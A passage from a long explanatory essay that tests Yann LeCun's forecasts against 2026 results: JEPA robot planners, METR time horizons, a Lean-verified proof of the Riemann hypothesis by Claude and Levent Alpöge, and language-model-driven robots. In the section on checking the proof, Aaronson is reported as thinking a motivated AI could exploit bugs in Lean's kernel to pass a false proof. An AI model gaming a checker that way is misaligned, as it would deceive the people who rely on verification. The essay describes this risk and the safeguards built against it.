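- **3 × 10²⁰:** moving while holding an object
- **10²¹:** reaching around an obstacle, with little further improvement after 10²²
- **10²²:** pushing an object toward a target

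No model had any success at the pushing task below about 10²² operations, and the ones that succeeded had at least 2 billion parameters. This was the only one of the four tasks in which the planner had to predict that touching an object would move it, because the arm's position was the same in the starting and goal images. But the standard for success was lenient. An attempt counted if the object, a bag of flour, moved at all toward its target 10 to 15 cm away.

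The researchers first trained the models to continue from their own predictions for only two steps. On the obstacle task, larger models trained this way often did worse than smaller ones, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with 1 billion. Performance improved steadily with computation only after the researchers extended these predictions to ten steps in the last phase of training.

### Success rates on a real arm

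Zholus and colleagues also tested all eight models on a real Franka arm. The planner received a single image of the finished state, without the intermediate images that V-JEPA 2 had needed. It could move the hand in any direction and open or close the gripper, but not rotate the hand. To make each plan, it tested 4,096 five-action sequences per round for at least ten rounds, which required more than 200,000 runs of the world model. This took several seconds even on a cluster of processors.

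The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. A "lift" succeeds if the robot holds the object in the air until the end of the attempt. A "pick and place" succeeds if the object ends up at its target, even if the robot dropped it on the way.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 50 million | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 million | 27 | 20 | 10 |
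| 300 million | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 billion | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Grasping and lifting clearly improved with size. The evidence for pick and place is much weaker, because the 2-billion-parameter model did best and the smallest and largest models differed by about three attempts in 30. (The paper gives 30 attempts per model and task, but a rate of 2% is impossible with 30 attempts, so the number must have varied.) The smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Models with 2 billion parameters or more tended to keep it closed, and the larger ones were better at recovering from a bad approach.

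The last two rows show vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. π0.5 succeeded at pick and place about twice as often as the largest planner but never succeeded at lifting an object, perhaps because the word "lift" is rare in the DROID instructions it learned from. Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, because the two kinds of system were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

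A goal image can't be misread in the way a verb can, but someone has to produce it. Here the researchers made each image by moving the robot through a preset motion and placing the object in its grip by hand, so they had to set up the result before they could ask for it. That is reasonable in an experiment, and it might suit a factory that repeats the same task all day. It would make little sense for a household robot, because someone would have to clear the table to make the image that asks the robot to clear it.

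### Planning at several levels

Several H-JEPA researchers, including LeCun, work at AMI Labs, so H-JEPA is better evidence than RoboJEPA of what the company is doing. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot had to walk to a place shown in an image. The robot succeeded in 18% of its attempts with one level of planning, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The drop from three levels to four may be due to chance, because the results come from three training runs and the four-level figure has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points.

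The three-level planner had two advantages over the single-level one. Its upper levels divided the journey into subgoals, and they measured distance in a latent space that kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs. At the lowest level, nearly every distant part of the maze looked equally far from the goal, so gradient descent had no usable slope to follow. At higher levels, the measured distance fell smoothly along the corridors toward the goal.

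The researchers tested subgoals and separate latent spaces individually. A planner that worked at a single level but measured distance in the upper latent spaces succeeded at most 22% of the time with the three-level model. HWM, an earlier design that divides the journey into subgoals but uses the same latent space at every level, achieved a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. The maze result therefore seems to depend on combining the two, which lends some support to LeCun's view that each level of a hierarchy needs its own description of the world.

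The advantage of separate latent spaces was smaller when a simulated arm moved a cube. In the four-room building and on block-pushing, HWM did about as well as H-JEPA. Both designs did badly on block-pushing once they had three levels, however much computation the planner used, probably because there was too little usable data. A model that looks further ahead needs longer training clips, and the recordings of block-pushing are short. The three-level model could use only 58% as many transitions as the single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%. A system meant to plan hours or days ahead would need equally long recordings.

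The system had a more basic problem on DROID, where scenes, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. Without an extra training term, it scored zero. The background is very easy to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording, so the encoder kept it and discarded the robot arm, the only thing the planner could control.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by training the model to infer the action taken between two successive latent states, which it can do only if those states include the arm. The need for this extra training means that the prediction loss and SIGReg are not enough when the surroundings vary, as they do almost everywhere outside a laboratory.

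The DROID results also involved no moving robot. The researchers compared each planned path of the robot's hand with the path a human operator had recorded, using the score

fidelity = (d₀ − d) / d₀

where d is the distance between the two paths and d₀ is the distance between the human's path and a hand that stays still. If the human moved the hand up to 40 cm from its starting point and the plan strayed from that path by up to 10 cm, the fidelity would be 75%. Two levels scored higher than one while using less computation. But a robot could follow a path closely and still miss the object, or reach the object by a different route and get a poor score. The researchers name tests on a physical robot as a next step.

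### When a lower predicted cost gives a worse result

An outside team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University later ran 30 H-JEPA models with two to four levels in the same four simulated environments (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *WARP-JEPA*). They found that the search for actions took up about 97% of the running time on long tasks, and that an average attempt took up to 92.5 seconds on a powerful processor.

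The researchers kept the world models unchanged and replaced most of the search with small networks that generate plans directly. At the top level, a network generates 32 plans, and the system selects the one with the lowest cost predicted by the world model. The lower levels work similarly, with 16 plans each. This made attempts 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the long tasks and about three times faster with the cube. It also raised the success rate by up to 33.3 percentage points.

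Less searching gave better results partly because gradient descent can get stuck, as it would in the yard. But on block-pushing, gradient descent found plans with a much lower predicted cost than the new method did, 16.9 against 73.7, and still succeeded less often, at 42% against 48%. Li and colleagues suggest that the optimiser was exploiting mistakes in the world model. Among thousands of possible plans, some will look excellent only because the model is wrong about them, and a thorough search is likely to find them. The researchers' networks avoid many such plans because they are trained partly to stay close to recorded behaviour.

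This finding weakens one of LeCun's arguments for planners, that they can search for longer when a problem is hard, because extra search helps only as far as the world model is accurate. It also suggests that LeCun's fast mode, in which a trained network replaces planning, could do more than save time. Unlike a pure policy, WARP-JEPA still uses the world model to check its networks' proposals before the robot acts.

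### World models trained on reward

The best-known success of a learned world model is DreamerV3, a different kind of system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch in the video game Minecraft, where a player must first find materials and make a series of tools.

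DreamerV3's world model predicts the next latent state, as a JEPA does, but it also predicts the reward. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that one network then learns to choose actions, and another to evaluate them, from sequences that the world model generates. Maes and colleagues point out that systems of this type no longer need the world model after training, because the trained network chooses actions by itself. The reward sets the goal during training, so a user can't give DreamerV3 a different goal by showing it a picture. It would need a new reward and more training.

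JEPA planners, by contrast, learn their world models without any reward and receive a goal only when someone runs them. This makes them more flexible, but they have to search for actions that lead to the goal, and so far they have succeeded only on tasks that take far fewer steps than getting a diamond in Minecraft. DreamerV3 is good evidence that learned world models are useful, but weaker evidence for LeCun's forecast, which is about systems that receive their goals as an input.

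### How far these results reach

The planners have improved quickly. In June 2025, V-JEPA 2 needed three images to move an object across a table, and 16 months later RoboJEPA could sometimes do it with one. Larger versions of RoboJEPA also performed better, and its developers could partly predict the improvement. If enough robot data becomes available, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at simple tasks like grasping cups.

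These tasks are still small. The real-robot attempts in the RoboJEPA tests lasted at most 20 steps, and the longer journeys in H-JEPA took place in simulation. The goals were all physical arrangements that a camera could photograph. Zholus and colleagues used no text, and Zhang and colleagues list goals expressed in words as future work. None of the planners has written a program, proved a theorem or drafted a contract, the kinds of work people now use LLMs for. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about whether goal-guided systems could take over in robotics, but almost none about whether they could replace LLMs elsewhere.

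These experiments also don't test the industrial uses LeCun has described for AMI Labs. A power plant produces readings from many sensors, and no single picture can show the desired outcome. JEPAs might well suit such data, but the evidence so far comes from camera footage of robots.

The planners in H-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA also lack the guardrail costs that are central to LeCun's case for safety. They score a plan only by its distance from the goal. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA do limit how far the hand can move in one step, which is a sensible precaution, but the limit applies regardless of what the world model predicts will happen.

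Most of the evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. LeCun is an author of V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and H-JEPA, as well as of PLDM and DINO-WM, LeWorldModel's main competitors. This is common in a young field, and the researchers have published their code. Outside tests are still valuable, as Li and colleagues showed when they confirmed that the hierarchical models can plan but found a fault in how they do it.

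In one experiment that did involve language, Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to an LLM and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. It achieved the best results at the time among models with about 8 billion parameters on several tests, including 84% on PerceptionTest. The encoder had learned without any text, so this was a success for LeCun's way of learning from video. But the system had no planner, and the LLM wrote the answers.

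## How far have scaled language models got?

In June 2025, when V-JEPA 2 was moving objects across a table, the best LLMs could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. By November 2026, one of them had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Progress has been fast enough to test several of the critics' claims.

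### Four claims and what became of them

LeCun's remarks about mathematics, reasoning and tools fairly described the models of 2024, but his warning that errors would multiply over long answers was also a forecast. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recalls predicting in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

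| Claim | Record up to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024: LLMs are not good for mathematics, reasoning or using tools | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, using a proof-checking program | No longer true |
| LeCun, 2024: errors multiply over long answers, and only a major redesign can fix this | The length of software task that LLMs complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours | Mostly wrong |
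| LeCun, 2025: LLMs lack complex planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more formal planning problems than the best conventional planner | Wrong where the rules are known |
| Marcus, 2024: verification will help mathematics most | The most striking results have come in mathematics | Right so far |

The second verdict depends on what counts as a redesign. Today's reasoning models are trained differently from the models of early 2024 and write much more before they answer. But they still generate one token at a time, which is the feature LeCun blamed. His more recent forecast, that 2027 will bring no "country of geniuses in a data center", can't be checked yet.

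### How long a task can a model finish?

The figures of 4 minutes and 12 hours come from METR, which measures models by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. "Length" here means how long a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results:

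P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If β is 0.6, close to what METR's figures for that model imply, the chance of success reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 70 minutes.

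| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

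Growth has accelerated. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will make up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Presumably it would slow because spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total computing budget.

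In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, and warned on the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. By August it had added no newer model. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

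METR's estimates of task length are also rough. It reckons that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately the ones whose length METR overestimated, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. A model's horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to allow for failures on easy tasks.

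None of this undermines the trend, because if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, the model would be only one doubling behind, or three to six months of progress. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, and the people it times are like new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

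### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an equivalent version about prime numbers. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. The expected number of primes up to a million would then be 78,627, which is 129 more than the actual number, 78,498. The hypothesis is that for every n the error stays below roughly √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Checking one value of n after another could never prove this, because there are infinitely many.

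On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found after months of work together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simpler "toy setting" and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem.

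The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related hypothesis, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for a million. Alpöge thinks this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians.

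He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages. The final stretch took under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and began with an OpenAI result that Alpöge and Claude built on.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, the prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2035. LeCun was therefore one of many who underestimated what LLMs would do in mathematics.

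### How 17 million lines of proof were checked

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He joked at first that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000.

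A day later, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had established four things:

1. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts had vetted it carefully.
2. Alpöge's code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
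3. The code proves the right theorem. Two independent programs compared its conclusion with Mathlib's statement and confirmed that they match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check matters because a checker can have bugs. Aaronson notes that faults in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such faults, though he saw no sign that this had happened. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that this worry had led him to write a new checker earlier in the year, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it on the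 complete file, and it accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in a little over three minutes. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. These checks make the theorem more secure than most that mathematicians have checked only by reading.

### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects to the idea that AI produced it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also understands AI, guided Claude for months. Marcus concludes that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. He may well be right, since nobody has shown a model proving the Riemann hypothesis from a one-line request.

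Models' reliance on human guidance is a good objection to the claim that AI can replace mathematicians, but it is weak evidence for LeCun's claim that LLMs can't reason. A collaborator who points a model toward a promising idea still can't do the model's reasoning in areas of mathematics the collaborator hasn't mastered.

Other results needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a comparison between Alpöge's months of work and a set of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. (Williams counts 706 results in the same release.) These results show that an LLM can produce new mathematics without an expert steering it at every stage. The problems were less famous than the Riemann Hypothesis, however, so the results don't prove that one prompt would have been enough for it.

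Success did not depend on one unusual partnership, either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that just before Thanksgiving, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is a simpler relative of P versus NP, which was still open in early December.

Marcus's other objection is more important for LeCun's forecast. He argues that the proof relied on resources that other fields, such as medicine and business, lack. These were Lean and the more than two million lines of formal mathematics in Mathlib, which hundreds if not thousands of people had built over several years. He compares the result to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was spectacular but didn't carry over to much else.

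The comparison only partly fits, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use for programming and office work. But the method does depend on checking, and even people who draw alarming conclusions from the proof accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus agree that the method depends on testing but disagree about how much can be tested. Yudkowsky's main worry is that AI research can be tested.

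The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the result is not a proper proof, because a proof must give people insight and 17 million lines of code do not. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and thinks this will probably take years. It is reasonable to expect mathematics to provide insight, but whether the result does so has no bearing on whether the model's reasoning was correct.

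### Can LLMs speed up AI research?

AI research is harder to check than mathematics, but much of it produces a measurable result, such as a model's error rate or a program's running time. METR's tasks include several of this kind. On one, which requires training a small language model by reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, succeeded every time. On another, about how a model's performance changes with its size, the success rate rose from 25% to 86%. METR has published these tasks, so a model could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

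A few tasks can change the results a lot. Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 when the tasks METR has published are excluded. The tasks are also small pieces of research with the goal already chosen, so success on them doesn't show that research as a whole is getting faster. Williams suggests that the Riemann proof could be an early sign of faster progress in AI, because it seems similar to the mathematical optimisation used to improve models, but he adds that nobody knows for sure.

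If LLMs speed up AI research, they could also help researchers find a better architecture sooner. That would make LeCun's dates more plausible, even though he considers LLMs a dead end.

### Why mathematics and code suit LLMs

Mathematics and programming have two features that favour LLMs. First, they consist of discrete symbols, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token, which it can't do for every possible next video frame. Second, a program or proof is complete as written and doesn't depend on lighting, friction or a faulty sensor.

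Second, a computer can check the results. A checker supplies rewards during training and stops errors from accumulating when the model is at work. If one step in a Lean proof is wrong, Lean rejects it, and the model can try again before building on the mistake. A proof of 17 million lines can therefore be correct even if the model that wrote it makes frequent mistakes.

Much office work consists of text whose quality no program can verify, such as contracts. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks is consistent with this. But agents have also been improving outside software, where METR found similar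 exponential growth from different starting points.

### What LeCun's concession does to his forecast

By the summer of 2026, LeCun had conceded that LLMs are good with discrete symbols and was calling them useless only for continuous, noisy data. This narrower claim could be correct without supporting his forecast that LLMs will be largely obsolete by 2031. People mostly use LLMs to write, program, translate and find information. These tasks all involve symbols, so a model's failure to understand video is no reason to stop using it for them.

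The forecast could still come true if robots and industrial control systems became so widespread that most AI applications involved continuous data. LLMs would then be a minority of AI systems, but they would hardly be obsolete, because they would still have all their present users. Alternatively, goal-guided systems could turn out to be better than LLMs at language and code as well. LeCun needs a new argument for that, because his old one was that LLMs couldn't reason or stay accurate over long answers.

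His best opportunity is probably in work with words that nobody can check automatically, where LLMs have the least impressive record. But a planner needs to score the outcomes it predicts, so someone would have to write or train a cost function that distinguishes, for example, a good contract from a bad one. The same function could also be used as the reward for training an LLM.

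## Can models built on tokens cope with the physical world?

In the Brown slides, LeCun writes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data, such as video or readings from an engine's sensors. He supports this by comparing LLMs with a four-year-old and with a teenager learning to drive. Robots that run on language models are now a more direct test of the claim.

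### Has a child seen more data than an LLM?

LeCun's calculation assumes that a child has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second:

- **LLM:** 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- **Child of four:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He was still using the comparison in July 2026, when *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

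The totals are so close that a small change in the assumptions would reverse their order. If each fibre carried half a byte a second, the LLM's total would be larger. LeCun's more important point is that vision supplies as many bytes in four years as a person could read in hundreds of thousands of years.

But the number of bytes doesn't show how much information they contain. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns almost nothing from them. Text is repetitive too, but video is far more so, because each moment looks much like the one before. In LeCun's defence, the eye removes some of the repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, and the repetition that remains can help a model learn. A model couldn't learn that objects persist if they didn't usually reappear in the next frame.

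Children born blind are a harder case for him. They receive none of this visual data but still learn that cups fall and doors open. They have touch and hearing, and they can act on things and feel what happens, which may matter more than the number of bytes they receive.

The comparison also counts only the text that AI models learn from, although current models train on images and video as well. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a robot model, DYNA-2, trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. At LeCun's estimate of two million bytes a second, that is over 60 times as much data as the four-year-old has seen. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's own group, learned from a similar amount of internet video and still sometimes failed to grasp a cup. If volume were the main obstacle, both models should be well ahead of the child. Researchers still need to explain why the child learns so much more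 from less data.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun also compares AI with a 17-year-old, who can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can without someone ready to take over. LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which cites The Korea Herald.

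But at the four-year-old's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, a 17-year-old has already spent 68,000 hours seeing, moving about and riding in other people's cars. So the 20 hours are more like fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a new job, than training from scratch.

Fine-tuning a robot can also be quick. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets other companies adapt its robot models. After four days with the service, one customer, Almond, had a two-armed robot smoothing the rough edges of small parts. That task is much easier than driving, and the usual fine-tuning process is still laborious. Developers record people doing the task by remote control, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. LeCun points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher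 without any such training.

So the gap in efficiency is real. But LeCun says the teenager succeeds because years of observation have taught them how the world works. This supports extensive pretraining, but doesn't show that it has to be the kind he favours.

### How a language model moves a robot arm

A vision-language-action model starts as an LLM that can also take images as input. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the method to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google gave the model a camera image and asked what the robot should do to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", whose photograph was on the counter. RT-2 answered with a string of numbers:

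1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217

The numbers 128, 91 and 241 set the gripper's position, the next three set its angle, and the last set how far it opened. The robot moved a few inches, took a new picture, and sent the same question again. A task could take dozens of rounds.

RT-2 learned this number code from more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots remotely. None of the demonstrations included Taylor Swift, but RT-2 could recognize her because it was also trained on data from the internet. The main reason for building a robot controller out of a language model is that the robot can then use what the model learned from the internet.

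Physical Intelligence, which five roboticists from Google co-founded, has changed the last step. Its π0.7 model has 5 billion parameters, 4 billion of them in a backbone taken from Google's open model Gemma 3. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works:

1. **See.** A vision encoder converts images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, into lists of numbers. The positions of the robot's joints also go in as numbers.
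2. **Read the prompt.** This names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"), and it asks for a certain speed, the highest quality and no mistakes.
3. **Combine.** The backbone processes the images and text together.
4. **Generate movements.** A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 motor commands, about one second of movement on most of the robots.
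5. **Act.** The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model prepares the next set.

The model is asked for quality because its training data includes clumsy and failed attempts. Without quality labels, it would tend to average good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training separate sets of models on the best 30%, 50%, and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Models without labels could get worse as poorer recordings were added, while models with labels kept improving because they could learn from a bad attempt without imitating it.

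π0.7 is only partly a token-based system. In training, its backbone learns to predict actions as tokens, but the commands that reach the motors are continuous values. An earlier version wrote the joint positions as text, and π0.7 no longer does. Engineers have been removing tokens from the parts of the system closest to the motors and sensors while keeping the pretrained language model in the middle. That supports LeCun's view that tokens suit continuous data badly, but not his advice to give up on LLMs.

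### How well do these robots handle unfamiliar tasks?

According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks, or at known tasks on a robot that has never done them.

In the most demanding test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience with remote-controlled robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The model also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, instead of copying the tilted grip in its training data.

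Longer tasks are harder for π0.7. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, because the task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. But a person could talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these instructions to train a version of the model that gives itself the steps. This version did about as well as the original had with a human coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

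It is hard to say how new any of these tasks were. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't always tell whether it contains something similar. Some of the human videos did show air fryers and other appliances.

Google released its latest model in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, two tasks at which the previous model had always failed. It also took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29%.

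Humanoid robots running the model have also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took. Even if the figure is accurate, one failure in 25 would be a nuisance in a factory that handles thousands of parts a day.

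The best robots run by systems built on language models do more varied work than any JEPA planner has, including jobs that involve soft cloth and several stages. So the claim that such systems "simply do not work" with camera data is wrong, though the robots are still far from a ten-year-old's general competence.

### Driverless cars

LeCun is right that Level 5 cars don't exist, but driverless taxis do. By 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities, and Baidu was running a similar service in China. These cars fall short of Level 5 because they work only in areas that their operators have prepared for and approved, a limit that doesn't apply to a teenager with a licence.

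Waymo's driverless cars are weak evidence for either side. They combine cameras, radar and laser scanners with detailed maps and with neural networks that the company trained specifically for driving. Waymo has said that its software also includes a vision-language model, trained with the help of Gemini, for rare situations that call for general knowledge. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the driving depends on that model. The service shows that a machine can drive safely without human-like learning, given enough engineering, but not that an LLM can drive.

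Researchers are testing a larger role for language models. Waymo's experimental EMMA model, from 2024, was built on Gemini and output the car's planned path as text. It could handle only a few camera frames at a time and did not use laser or radar data. *GroundingPI* (2026) trains one vision-language model to locate things in images, then uses it for both driving and robot manipulation.

### Can video generators simulate the world?

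LeCun's objection to predicting every detail also applies to generative world models, which produce images or video of what happens next. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, surveys them for the French data-protection authority:

| Type | Examples | What they can do | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | Genie 2, Muse | Respond to a player's actions for a minute or two | Can't sustain a full session, and lack long-term reasoning |
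| 3D scenes | Marble | Turn text, photos or video into a scene that users can edit | The scene is static |
| Physical simulators | GAIA-2, Cosmos | Generate varied surroundings for training cars and robots | Work best in narrow settings, without complex groups of agents |
| Video generators | Sora, Veo | Produce realistic clips | Offer no way to try a different action; Sora also gets forces, fluids and shadows wrong |

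By August 2025, Genie 3 could already keep interactive scenes consistent for several minutes. That would be long enough to rehearse picking up a cup, but not cooking a meal.

A realistic video can also be a poor guide to action. If a generated glass slides off a table and lands intact, the video may look fine, but a robot trained on it would learn that glasses don't break when they fall. This is a good reason to test video models on whether they predict outcomes correctly instead of on how realistic their videos look.

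π0.7 nonetheless gets useful help from a generative model. A second network, which started as a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later if the current step goes well. The robot then works toward this picture, and the generator draws a new one at least every four seconds. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all its training examples went the other way. The pictures were critical to its success. They also improved shirt-folding on the unfamiliar arms.

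The π0.7 results suggest that LeCun's advice to abandon generative models is too sweeping. The generator only has to show roughly where the shirt's sleeves should be, without getting every thread right.

### Questions that people find easy

Robots have to see accurately before they can act, and even the best models still make elementary mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. In one, the model is shown some mugs of coffee and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

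The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether the models were right consistently across variants and repeated attempts. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

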